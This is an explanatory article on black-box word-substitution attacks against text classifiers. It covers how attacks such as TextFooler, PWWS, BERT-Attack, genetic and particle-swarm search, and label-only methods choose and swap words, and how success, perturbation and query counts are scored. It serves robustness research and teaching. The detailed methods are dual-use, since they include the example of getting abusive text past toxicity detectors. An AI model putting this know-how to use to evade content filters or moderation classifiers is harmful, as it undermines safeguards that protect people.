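# Black-box word-substitution attacks on text classifiers, and how their success is weighed against the number and size of edits

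## What is a black-box word-substitution attack, and how is it scored?

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. A word-substitution attack changes the classifier's label for a text by replacing a few words, usually with near-synonyms, while a human reader would still choose the original label.

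*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced an open-source library for running such attacks, opens with a five-word film review. A sentiment classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When the attack replaces "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier labels the review negative with 100% confidence. The edited review is an adversarial example because the label changed even though the meaning hardly did.

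The classifier under attack is called the victim classifier. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows nothing about its architecture, parameters or training data, and can only submit texts and read the outputs. Each submission is one query. For each word it may replace, the attack has a candidate set, which is a list of possible substitutes. "Spotless" came from TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). TextFooler fills the candidate set with up to 50 of the nearest words in a word-vector space where synonyms lie close together, then drops any word whose part of speech differs from the original's.

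Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, split the attack into two steps, choosing a word to replace and then choosing its replacement. In their example, the attack changes "wonderful" to "wondrous" and "quickly" to "sooner" in a grateful 20-word review of a business named FastMed, and the classifier's label changes from positive to negative.

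Trying every combination of substitutions is impractical. If each of W words has T candidate substitutes, there are (T + 1)^W possible texts (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021, *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*), because each word can also stay as it is. A text of 20 words with 50 candidates each has about 10^34 possible versions, and 475,000 of them differ from the original in exactly two words. An attack is therefore a search, and a good one finds a text that flips the classifier's label in few queries.

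Researchers usually run these attacks to test a classifier's robustness before anyone relies on it. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) argues for such testing of large language models, and attacks GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on four sensitive classification tasks. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which small changes to abusive phrases got them past Google's toxic-comment detector.

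### What the attacker can see

Zang and colleagues sort attacks by what they need from the victim, and their four kinds cover the field well.

In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model and can compute gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a small change in each input word. This makes the influential words easy to find. Outsiders rarely have such access to a deployed system.

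In a score-based, or soft-label, attack, the attacker sees the victim model's confidence in each label, and so learns something even from replacements that don't change the label. For example, if a replacement lowers the confidence in "positive" from 99% to 80%, the attacker knows the edit helped. TextFooler is a score-based attack.

In a label-only (hard-label) attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label. If the label is "positive" both before and after an edit, the attacker learns almost nothing about whether the edit came closer to changing it.

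In the strictest setting, the attacker sends no queries while preparing the text. Na, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Q-FAKER*, train a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim, on the same task but with different data. They use it to produce one adversarial text, then try that text once on the victim. This is a transfer attack, which relies on different models making similar mistakes. Q-FAKER has the same access setting as word substitution but edits differently, keeping the first half of a text and generating the rest. Na and colleagues argue that this setting is practical because most classifiers sit inside a larger system, where an outsider may see what the system does but not the classifier's output, and because a long run of queries looks suspicious.

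The terminology is inconsistent, which can mislead a reader who compares papers. Maheshwary and colleagues describe black-box attacks as those that use confidence scores. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) uses "decision-based" for label-only attacks. Na and colleagues use "hard black-box" for attacks with no access at all, which is easy to confuse with "hard-label". A success rate in one of these settings is a poor guide to the success rate in another, because a label-only attacker has a much harder job than one who sees scores.

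### Words, characters and whole sentences

Besides replacing words, attacks commonly edit characters or whole sentences. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a test of language models that write peer reviews, uses DeepWordBug for characters, TextFooler and BERT-Attack for words, and StyleAdv for sentences.

A character edit might misspell "achieve" as "acheive" or replace a capital I with a lower-case l, two examples from the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021). Such edits preserve the meaning but are visible as errors, and Zang and colleagues consider them easy to defend against. Rewriting a whole sentence produces fluent text without misspellings, but the paraphrase can change the meaning so much that the original label is no longer correct, in which case the classifier has not made a mistake.

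Word substitution keeps the structure of the sentence and, normally, the number of words, so one can compare the original and altered texts word by word and count the positions where they differ. This count is called the Hamming distance. Insertions and deletions shift the words that follow, so measuring them requires Levenshtein distance, which counts insertions and deletions as well as substitutions.

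Word substitution can also change a text's meaning. In an example from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), an attack changes the description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", so the classifier's switch from negative to positive is not obviously wrong.

### Scoring an attack

Suppose a researcher takes N test texts, the victim classifies C of them correctly, and the attack flips F of those C. Two numbers describe the outcome:

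attack success rate = F / C

after-attack accuracy = (C − F) / N

If the victim classifier gets 90 of 100 texts right and an attack flips 60 of those 90, the success rate is 60/90, or 66.7%. The classifier is still right on 30 of the 100 texts, so after-attack accuracy is 30%. The 10 texts it got wrong before the attack lower after-attack accuracy but are excluded from the success rate, because they had no correct prediction to flip.

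After-attack accuracy equals the original accuracy times (1 − success rate), so when a paper reports only one of the two measures, readers can calculate the other using the original accuracy. For example, Jin and colleagues report an original accuracy of 96.0% and an after-attack accuracy of 2.1% for one classifier of Yelp reviews. These figures give a success rate of 97.8%, which matches the one they report elsewhere in the paper.

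Any wrong label normally counts as a flip. Roth and colleagues call this an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label. The two are the same when there are only two labels.

Neither measure reveals how much of the text the attack had to change. For that, researchers use the perturbation rate. If the original text has words w₁ to wₙ and the edited text has w′₁ to w′ₙ, then

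perturbation rate = (1/n) × (number of positions i where w′ᵢ ≠ wᵢ)

The FastMed review has 20 words and two changes, so its perturbation rate is 10%. "Spotless performance by the actor" has one change in five words, so its rate is 20%. Papers usually average the rate over successful attacks only.

The perturbation rate treats every replacement alike, whether "perfect" becomes "spotless" or "dreadful". The similarity score is meant to catch the difference. A sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole text into a list of numbers, converts the original into a vector u and the edited text into a vector v. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

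similarity score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way. Jin and colleagues use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder to compute the vectors, as do many later papers. However, Roth and colleagues concluded in 2021 that no automatic score came close to human judgement of meaning.

The last measure is the query count, the number of texts the attack submits to the victim while working on one original. Papers report the average:

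average query count = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₘ) / m

where qⱼ is the number of queries spent on text j and m is the number of texts in the average. It matters which texts those are. Maheshwary and colleagues average over the adversarial examples that their attack produced, which leaves out queries spent on failures. TextFooler needed 123 queries per text in its cheapest sentiment test, on short film reviews, and 1,134 in its most expensive, on long ones. Li and Yang put a price on this in 1,000-query terms: at Google Cloud's rates, an adversarial example from a text of about 500 characters would cost between $0.50 and $1.

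Recent papers also use these measures to define success. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026), a study of label-only attacks, counts a flipped label as a success only if the perturbation rate is at most 10% (the edit cap), the similarity score is at least 0.9, and the attack has used at most 1,000 queries (the query budget). *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) allows just 100 queries in its main comparison. The "Spotless" example would fail under the OASIS rules because changing one word in five exceeds the 10% cap. A success rate can therefore be interpreted only alongside the limits used to calculate it.

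### The datasets, and what a percentage means in words

*Elephant in the Room* (2020), an evaluation of attacks on sentiment classifiers, found that text length and classifier architecture both substantially affect how well an attack performs. Studies of these attacks often use the same five English datasets. Four contain reviews labeled positive or negative. SST-2 and MR contain single sentences about films, IMDB contains full-length film reviews, and Yelp contains customer reviews. The fifth, AG News, contains news items sorted into four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). Researchers typically attack about 1,000 texts from each dataset.

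The lengths below come from Jin and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues, whose figures differ slightly for MR and Yelp. The last two columns are calculated for a text of average length.

| Dataset | Average length in words | One changed word, as a perturbation rate | Changes that a 10% edit cap allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8 | 12.5% | 0 |
| MR | 18–20 | 5–6% | 1–2 |
| AG News | 43 | 2.3% | 4 |
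| Yelp | 133–152 | 0.7–0.8% | 13–15 |
| IMDB | 215 | 0.5% | 21 |

Under the same cap, an attacker can replace 21 words in an average IMDB review but none in an average SST-2 sentence. Liang and colleagues restricted their SST-2 sample to sentences of more than ten tokens (words or punctuation marks) because shorter ones could not meet their limit.

Average perturbation rates also need converting into numbers of words. Against one classifier, PivotAttack has an average perturbation rate of 5.1% on MR and 1.4% on Yelp. That is about one word in an MR sentence and nearly two in a 133-word Yelp review, so the lower percentage on Yelp means more changed words.

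### The victims

WordCNN, a convolutional network, is the simplest of the models usually attacked. It scans the text in windows of three, four or five words for patterns that favour a label. WordLSTM, a recurrent network, processes the text word by word in both directions and keeps a running memory. Both start from pretrained word vectors and learn the classification task from labelled examples.

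BERT first learns general patterns of language from a large body of text, and researchers then fine-tune it by training it further on the labelled task. It represents each word based on the words around it, and the standard version has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters. Its variants share this basic design, but DistilBERT has six layers, ALBERT saves parameters by sharing them between layers, and RoBERTa is BERT retrained with a better procedure.

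Large language models can also classify text when prompted. Liang and colleagues prompt Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) to label a text by replying with 0 for negative or 1 for positive. This is called zero-shot classification because the models get no further training for the task. They also attack a fine-tuned Qwen2.5. They exclude texts from the evaluation when a model refuses to answer. These models are very small by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones.

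Zero-shot victims also show why a success rate should be reported with the victim's original accuracy. On Yahoo, a dataset of questions in ten topics, PivotAttack has a success rate of 93.5% against zero-shot Qwen2.5 and 42.3% against WordLSTM. But before the attack, Qwen2.5 classified only 23.7% of the Yahoo texts correctly, while WordLSTM classified 73.7% correctly. If both success rates count only texts the victim originally classified correctly, the attack lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy by about 22 percentage points and WordLSTM's by about 31.

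## How does an attack use confidence scores to choose words?

A score-based attack uses the victim classifier's confidence scores to decide both which positions in the text to change and which word to put in each.

Most of the methods below come from papers published from 2018 to 2020. They are worth knowing in detail because newer attacks still reuse their parts, but their success rates were measured on classifiers from those years.

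### Where the replacement words come from

An attack can only choose words from its candidate set. The oldest source of candidates is a thesaurus. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. WordNet has few synonyms for names, so PWWS swaps a name for another of the same type, such as one place for another. It picks the name that occurs most often outside the texts of the correct class. The swap keeps the grammar intact but changes the facts in the text, such as which city it is about.

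Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, found that WordNet gives an average of only 3.55 substitutes per word in IMDB reviews, and none for "pie" in a sentence about a pie dish. They instead used HowNet, which labels over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. One word may replace another if a sense of the first has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the second. This gives 13.92 substitutes per word on IMDB, and more than 60 for "pie", including "cake", "pizza", "cheese" and "ham". Words that share sememes often belong to the same category without being synonyms, so replacing "pie" with "ham" changes what a sentence means but would rarely change whether a review is positive.

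Word vectors are a third source. A program learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Antonyms often appear in similar contexts too. For example, "an expensive hotel" and "an inexpensive hotel" can have the same words on either side. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that "cheaper" and "inexpensive" are among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a popular set of vectors. If an attack on a sentiment classifier used such neighbours, it could reverse the meaning of a review and still count the new label as a success.

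Counter-fitting adjusts the vectors to fix this, using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Let d be the distance between two words before the adjustment and d′ the distance after it, where distance means 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The procedure moves the vectors so as to minimise

cost = Σ max(0, 1 − d′) over antonym pairs + Σ d′ over synonym pairs + Σ max(0, d′ − d) over pairs that began as close neighbours

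The antonym term pushes opposites apart until their vectors are at right angles, where d′ = 1 and the penalty is zero. The synonym term pulls synonyms together. The last term penalises moving apart words that were close at the start, which preserves the information the vectors already held from text. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". TextFooler uses word vectors of this kind and accepts only neighbours whose cosine similarity with the original word is at least 0.7.

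A thesaurus or a fixed vector gives the same substitutes for a word wherever it appears. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where such a method may replace "poor" with "broke". BAE instead uses BERT, which is called a masked language model because it was trained partly by filling in hidden words. The attack hides the word it will replace and takes BERT's 50 most likely fillers. These fit the sentence well but may not keep the hidden word's meaning. If "good" is hidden in "the food was good", the fillers may well include "bad".

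The attack in *BERT-ATTACK* leaves the word visible and takes BERT's top predictions for its position as candidate replacements. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) reason that if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, whereas a visible "cat" steers the predictions towards related words. One pass through BERT also gives candidates for every position in the text, while BAE has to run the model again for each word. Because BERT-Attack's candidates all come from that one pass, they don't reflect edits the attack has already made.

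BERT splits rare words into pieces, so BERT-Attack has to combine the predictions for each piece. A word in two pieces with 50 predictions each gives 2,500 combinations, which BERT-Attack ranks by the probability BERT assigns them. The attack lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on Yelp to 5.1% with this step and 7.1% without it.

### Filters

Every source of candidate words includes some bad ones, so attacks filter them. TextFooler's part-of-speech filter, for example, would remove "afford" as a substitute for "expensive". The filter can fail when a word has two roles. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler changed "is biking" to "is motorcycle". A stop-word filter prevents changes to very common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

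TextFooler and BAE also reject a candidate if the edited text's similarity score falls below a threshold, which BAE sets at 0.8. This threshold is BAE's main guard against replacing a word with its opposite, such as "good" with "bad". BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms for sentiment classification, but Li and colleagues concede that antonyms and unrelated words still get through.

Filters make an attack harder. When Jin and colleagues removed the similarity filter from TextFooler, BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the average number of queries fell from 166 to 131. The average similarity score also fell, from 0.65 to 0.58. In a comment on animated faces, the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the filter and with "diction" when it didn't.

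### Ranking the words, then replacing them

TextFooler decides where to edit by deleting each word in turn and querying the victim. Write F_Y(X) for the victim's confidence in the correct label Y for text X. Then

importance of word i = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without word i)

If deleting the word changes the label to Z, the attack adds the rise in confidence in Z to the word's score. With two labels whose confidences sum to 1, this doubles the score.

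After dropping stop words, TextFooler goes through the remaining words from most to least important. For each word, it gathers candidate replacements, filters them, and queries the victim with each remaining candidate substituted into the text. If any candidates flip the label, it chooses the one among them with the highest similarity score and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the victim's confidence most, if any lowers it, and moves on to the next word. The procedure is greedy because it takes the best available edit at each word and never revises it.

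This example uses the five-word review "The service was truly great" and invented confidence values. Three candidate replacements for "great" and three for "truly" pass the filters.

| Query | Text submitted | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The service was truly great | 0.96 |
| 2 | service was truly great | 0.95 |
| 3 | The was truly great | 0.93 |
| 4 | The service truly great | 0.95 |
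| 5 | The service was great | 0.90 |
| 6 | The service was truly | 0.58 |
| 7 | The service was truly terrific | 0.95 |
| 8 | The service was truly tremendous | 0.88 |
| 9 | The service was truly grand | 0.71 |
| 10 | The service was really grand | 0.66 |
| 11 | The service was genuinely grand | 0.48 |
| 12 | The service was honestly grand | 0.45 |

Queries 2 to 6 give importance scores of 0.01 for "The", 0.03 for "service", 0.01 for "was", 0.06 for "truly" and 0.38 for "great". The attack drops "The" and "was" as stop words and starts with "great". None of the three candidates flips the label, so the attack keeps "grand", which lowers the confidence to 0.71. It then tries "truly". Both "genuinely" and "honestly" take the confidence below 0.5. If "genuinely" has the higher similarity score, the attack chooses it, even though "honestly" lowers the confidence further. The attack has used 12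 queries and changed two of the five words, a perturbation rate of 40%.

Ranking takes one query per word, so longer texts need more queries. In short texts, testing candidate replacements takes more queries than ranking. On MR, where texts average 20 words, TextFooler uses an average of 166 queries against BERT. The first query and the ranking account for about 21 of these, leaving about 145 for the rest of the attack.

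Ranking the words makes TextFooler much more effective at the same perturbation rate. When Jin and colleagues held that rate fixed but replaced words in random order, BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when TextFooler ranked the words.

### Weighing a word by its best synonym

An important word can lack a useful substitute. If every synonym of "great" leaves the confidence at 0.95, ranking "great" highly does little to help the attacker. PWWS therefore tests each word's synonyms before setting the order in which to replace words.

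It first measures each word's saliency, S, which is the fall in confidence when a token meaning "unknown word" takes the word's place. Next it tries all the candidates for each word in the original text and records the largest fall any of them achieves, ΔP. The score that sets the order is

Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ, where softmax(S)ᵢ = e^(Sᵢ) / (e^(S₁) + … + e^(Sₙ))

The attack then replaces words from the highest H to the lowest, each with the synonym it has already picked, until the label flips.

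Suppose that in the five-word review the saliencies equal the deletion scores, and that "service" has two candidates, "help" and "servicing". On the original text, the best candidate for "great" lowers the confidence by 0.25, the best for "service" by 0.15 and the best for "truly" by 0.07. The softmax weights are 0.26, 0.18 and 0.19, so the H scores are 0.066, 0.028 and 0.013. PWWS therefore changes "service" before "truly", the reverse of TextFooler's order. It uses 6 queries on the original text and the saliencies, and 8 on the candidates. One of those 8 already tested "grand" alone, so query 15 is "The servicing was truly grand". If that flips the label, PWWS has used three more queries than TextFooler for the same number of edits.

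The softmax weights in this example are close together, as they usually are. Two words whose saliencies differ by 0.1 get weights that differ by only about 10%, because e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. Unless one word dominates the prediction, the order in which the attack replaces words depends mostly on how much each synonym lowers the classifier's confidence.

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with an attack that uses the same WordNet synonyms but orders words by saliency alone. On IMDB, PWWS reduced a convolutional classifier's accuracy to 5.5% by replacing 3.8% of the words, while the saliency attack reduced it to 9.6% by replacing 14.4%. Against a recurrent network, the replacement rates were much closer, at 3.4% for PWWS and 4.7% for the saliency attack.

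### BERT-Attack and BAE in use

BERT-Attack and BAE keep the rank-and-replace procedure and mainly change the source of the candidate words. BAE ranks words by deleting each one, as TextFooler does. BERT-Attack ranks them by replacing each one with a mask token, then attacks only a set percentage of the top-ranked words.

Li and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell to 5.1% under BERT-Attack and 6.6% under TextFooler. The attacks differed more in the number of edits and queries. BERT-Attack changed 4.1% of the words and used 273 queries per text, while TextFooler changed 12.8% and used 743. Some of the edits look harmless. In one long negative IMDB review, changing "story" to "plot" in the last line was enough to make the label positive. Others are less natural, such as "i inordinately recommend it" for "i highly recommend it".

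BAE's record is more mixed. Its best results come from modes that insert new words, which fall outside word substitution. In the mode that only replaces words, it lowered a convolutional classifier's accuracy on Yelp to 23%, compared with 36% for TextFooler. It was weaker than TextFooler against BERT, lowering accuracy to 31% on Yelp and 44% on MR, compared with TextFooler's 27% and 31%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that replacement words chosen by BERT do little to disturb a classifier that started from the same parameters. BERT-Attack's results count against this explanation, since it also takes its words from BERT and does very well against BERT classifiers. BAE's filters may partly explain the difference, but the two papers differ in too many other ways to tell.

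### Searching with a population of texts

A greedy attack keeps every edit it makes, even if a substitution such as "grand" turns out to work badly with the others. Population methods maintain many edited versions of the text at once and combine them.

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. Its basic move changes one word:

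1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in a counter-fitted vector space.
2. Take its eight nearest neighbours, within a maximum distance.
3. Keep the four that a language model rates as fitting the context best.
4. Query the victim with each and insert the one that most raises the confidence in the wrong label the attacker wants.

The attack makes this move 60 times on the original text to create a population of 60 versions. A version's fitness is the victim's confidence in the wrong label. If the fittest version has flipped the label, the attack stops. Otherwise, that version passes unchanged into the next generation, and the attack breeds 59 others. For each, it picks two parents at random, favoring fitter versions, and takes each word at random from one parent or the other. It then makes one more single-word change. The attack runs for up to 20 generations.

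Breeding can also undo edits, because a child may inherit the original word from one parent where the other has a substitute. Against a recurrent classifier of IMDB reviews, the genetic attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words. Repeating the basic move alone succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words. Alzantot and colleagues cut the reviews to 100 words and counted any attack that changed more than 20% of the words as a failure.

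The price is in queries. With four candidates per move and 60 versions per generation, 20 generations take about 5,000.

Zang and colleagues, who introduced sememe candidates, replaced breeding with particle swarm optimisation. Each of the 60 particles is a version of the text that starts with one random substitution. The attack records the best version found by each particle and by the whole swarm, again judged by confidence in the wrong label. Particles then change by copying words from these best versions.

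A number called the velocity controls the copying at each word position. The attack updates it by

v ← ωv + (1 − ω) × [I(own best, current) + I(swarm best, current)]

where I is 1 if the two versions have the same word at that position and −1 if they differ. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the run, so old velocities matter less and less. The chance of copying a word is 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), which is 27% at v = −1 and 73% at v = 1. As printed, the rule lowers the velocity where the words differ, making a copy less likely exactly where it would change something. The opposite sign would better suit the stated aim of gathering the particles around the best versions.

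Particles mostly move towards their own best version early on and towards the swarm's best later. After each round, the attack may also make a random substitution in a particle, with probability 1 − 2 × (share of words already changed). The substitution is therefore certain for an unedited text, has a 50% chance when a quarter of the words have changed, and never happens when half have changed.

Zang and colleagues tested every combination of three candidate sources and three search methods to separate the effect of the candidates from that of the search. Against BERT on SST-2, greedy search had a success rate of 64.6% with WordNet synonyms and 74.8% with sememes, while particle swarm search had 80.9% with synonyms and 91.2% with sememes. Switching from greedy to particle swarm search therefore raised the success rate more than switching from synonyms to sememes did. In the same comparison,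 the row for sememes with genetic search is identical in all six columns to the row for word vectors with particle swarm search, so one of them is probably a copying error.

### What a better search costs

Many of these papers introduced a new search method along with new candidate words or filters, then compared the complete attack with older ones. For example, Jin and colleagues reported a success rate on IMDB of 99.7% for TextFooler and 97.0% for the genetic attack, but TextFooler screened its texts with a sentence encoder, while the genetic attack used a language model. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) kept the candidates and filters fixed and changed only the search.

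Their benchmark adds two methods, full greedy search and beam search. At each step, full greedy search tries every candidate at every position and makes the single best change, without ranking the words beforehand. In the five-word example, it would test all eight candidates, choose "grand", then test the five candidates for the two unchanged words, for a total of 14 queries. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best texts at each step instead of one.

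For a text of W words with T candidates each, ranking needs on the order of W × T queries and full greedy search W² × T, because it may have to go through the text once for every word it changes. Beam search multiplies the greedy cost by the number of texts it carries. These results are for BERT with WordNet candidates:

| Search | Success, Yelp | Queries, Yelp | Words changed, Yelp | Success, MR | Queries, MR |
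|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.9% | 118 | 11.2% | 53.4% | 24 |
| Deletion ranking | 54.3% | 238 | 9.4% | 54.0% | 40 |
| PWWS ranking | 58.2% | 395 | 6.1% | 58.2% | 71 |
| Full greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam, eight texts | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.7% | 65.4% | 2,078 |

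The query counts are averages over successful attacks. The shares of words changed cover only texts on which every method succeeded.

On Yelp, the particle swarm's success rate is about 21 percentage points higher than deletion ranking's, but it uses 122 times as many queries. On short MR texts, its success rate is no higher than beam search's, and it uses almost seven times as many queries. Across the benchmark's 15 settings, the genetic algorithm has a higher success rate than beam search in only one and needs more queries in 11.

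Which method succeeds most often depends on the query budget. When Yoo and colleagues varied the budget on Yelp and MR, ranking methods had relatively high success rates after few queries, but full greedy and beam search overtook them as the budget grew. Population methods did worse. At the smallest budgets, random order beat deletion ranking because it starts replacing words immediately, while deletion ranking first uses queries to rank them. The results differed on SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, because its sentences are so short that the ranking queries never gave an advantage. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranking for anything longer than a few sentences.

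Random order does surprisingly well in the table, given how badly it did in Jin and colleagues' test. Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words the attack could change, whereas Yoo and colleagues let it continue until it had tried every word. Without a cap on edits, an attack can still succeed after starting with the wrong words. A good order mainly reduces the number of edits, and on Yelp, full greedy search changes half as many words as deletion ranking.

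The source of candidate words affected the success rate more than the choice of search method did. Full greedy search against BERT on Yelp succeeded 39.5% of the time with counter-fitted vectors, 63.2% with WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet. The filters also differed somewhat between the three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word source. Still, a high success rate may only mean that the attack accepts looser substitutes.

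### Spending fewer queries on the ranking

Deletion ranking uses few queries by the standards of the benchmark, but on an average IMDB review it still needs 215 before it changes a word. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) try to reduce that number in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*.

BinarySelect, which later work builds on, searches for an influential word by removing each half of the text in turn. It keeps the half whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence more, splits that half again, and continues down to a single word. In a 200-word text, this takes about 16 queries instead of 200. The method can miss an influential word if the half containing it seems unimportant as a whole.

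Hybrid Select divides the text into N parts instead of two and stops dividing once a part is no longer than 10% of the text. It then deletes the words in that part one by one, as TextFooler would. With N = 3, three successive divisions narrow a 200-word text to parts of about 67, 22 and 7 words. The divisions take nine queries, and the single-word deletions take about seven more. A sentence-level version makes its first division at sentence boundaries. Dynamic Select chooses N based on the length of the text. It sorts a separate set of texts into five length groups and finds which N needs the fewest queries in each. For IMDB, N = 3 needed the fewest for texts of up to 600 words.

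Belde and colleagues tested these methods with WordNet replacements on six victims, from DistilBERT to Llama 3. They report up to 25.82% fewer queries and give the example of a drop from 484 to 362 against DistilBERT on IMDB. That example uses BinarySelect as the baseline. Deletion ranking, the usual method, needed 425 queries, so the reduction relative to it was 15%, with success rates of 98% and 99%. Against GPT-2, the sentence-level version made a larger difference, cutting queries from 593 to 428 while the success rate rose from 90% to 98%. Against Llama 3, the best variant needed 415 queries, only slightly fewer than the 430 for ranking.

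Dynamic Select on its own needed fewer queries than deletion ranking against only one of the six victim models on IMDB. Combining it with Hybrid Select helped in several cases, but the combination's success rate on IMDB fell to 69% against GPT-2 and 73% against GPT-Neo. Splitting by sentence helped less on short news items. Against DistilBERT on AG News, it took 164 queries, compared with 153 for deletion ranking and 138 for the word-level version.

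Fewer queries also meant more edits. The 362-query attack on DistilBERT changed 9% of the words, or about 19 in an average IMDB review, and deletion ranking changed 7%, or about 15. In the same setting, Belde and colleagues found that PWWS changed 5% with 1,498 queries, and that CLARE, another attack that uses a masked language model, changed 1% with 29,460. When the attack could change at most 15 words, deletion ranking succeeded 56% of the time with 250 queries. Three-way splitting without the word-by-word stage used only 83 queries but succeeded 41% of the time.

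## How does an attack work when it sees only the label, or nothing?

An attacker who sees only labels can't rank words by deleting them. The review "The service was truly great" stays labeled "positive" whichever word is deleted, so all five words look equally important. The attacker can't compare replacements either, because replacing "great" with "grand" or "terrific" also leaves the label at "positive".

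*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) roughly ranks a text's sentences by importance, using only labels. It first queries each sentence alone and separates those that get the whole text's label from those that don't. It joins the second group into one text, which should have the opposite label, and then adds sentences from the first group. Sentences that restore the original label when added singly rank highest, followed by those that do so only in pairs, and so on. The attack can then accept a replacement that flips the label of a single sentence, even if the whole text keeps its label. This gives the attacker more feedback, but the number of sentence combinations can double with each extra sentence. The method also does little for MR, where the texts are single sentences.

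### Flip the label first, then repair the text

Most later attacks start by changing too many words. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* introduced this approach with an attack that other papers call HLA, HLBB or HLGA. It has three stages:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms, one at a time, until the label flips or 30% of the words have changed. The synonyms come from each word's 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted vector space.
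2. Put original words back wherever the label stays wrong without the substitute.
3. Exchange the remaining substitutes for words closer to the originals, keeping only exchanges that leave the label wrong.

If F(X) is the victim's label for text X, the attack looks for the edited text X* that solves

maximise Sim(X, X*) subject to F(X*) ≠ F(X)

The attacker can compute the similarity score without querying the victim model. The score gives the search a gradual signal that the label doesn't provide, so the attacker only needs queries to check whether the label is still wrong.

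Suppose the first stage changes "service" to "help", "truly" to "genuinely" and "great" to "grand" in the five-word review, and the third change flips the label to "negative". This example ignores the 30% limit, which would allow only one change in so short a text. The second stage tries restoring each original word in turn. Restoring "service" gives "The service was genuinely grand", which the classifier still labels "negative", so "service" stays. Restoring "truly" or "great" would bring back the "positive" label, so their substitutes remain. The third stage then tries "tremendous" in place of "grand". If the label returns to "positive", the attack keeps "grand".

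The first stage determines whether the attack succeeds. Once the label has flipped, the later stages keep it flipped and can only make the text more like the original. Attacks that share a first stage therefore have the same success rate but differ in how many words they change and how far each replacement is from the original word.

### Five versions of the last stage

HLA's last stage is a genetic algorithm. It works on texts that already have a wrong label and selects them by similarity to the original, whereas Alzantot and colleagues' earlier algorithm selected texts that raised the victim's confidence in a wrong label. Each mutation restores the original word at one changed position. If that makes the label correct again, the algorithm tries every synonym there and keeps the one that gives the highest similarity while the label stays wrong. HLA makes one mutated version per changed position,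 then combines pairs of versions word by word, for up to 100 rounds. With four changed words and 50 synonyms for each, the first set of mutations alone can take about 200 queries.

TextHoaxer and LeapAttack replaced the genetic search with estimated gradients. TextHoaxer stores its edits as a matrix in which each row is the vector from an original word to its substitute. It adjusts the matrix to balance three aims: keeping the similarity score high, the vectors short and the number of changed words low. LeapAttack alternates between vectors and actual words. It moves the text closer to the decision boundary, where the label changes, estimates a gradient there and looks for words in that direction. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that inaccurate gradient estimates waste queries in both attacks.

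In *SSPAttack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues search for substitutes near one that already works. The attack samples five synonyms for a changed position. It picks an "anchor" from those that keep the label wrong, preferring one close to the original word. It then queries the synonyms that are at least as similar to the anchor as to the original, in order of similarity to the original. The first one that keeps the label wrong becomes the new substitute. Words near the anchor probably have a similar effect on the classifier, so the attack can skip the rest of the synonyms.

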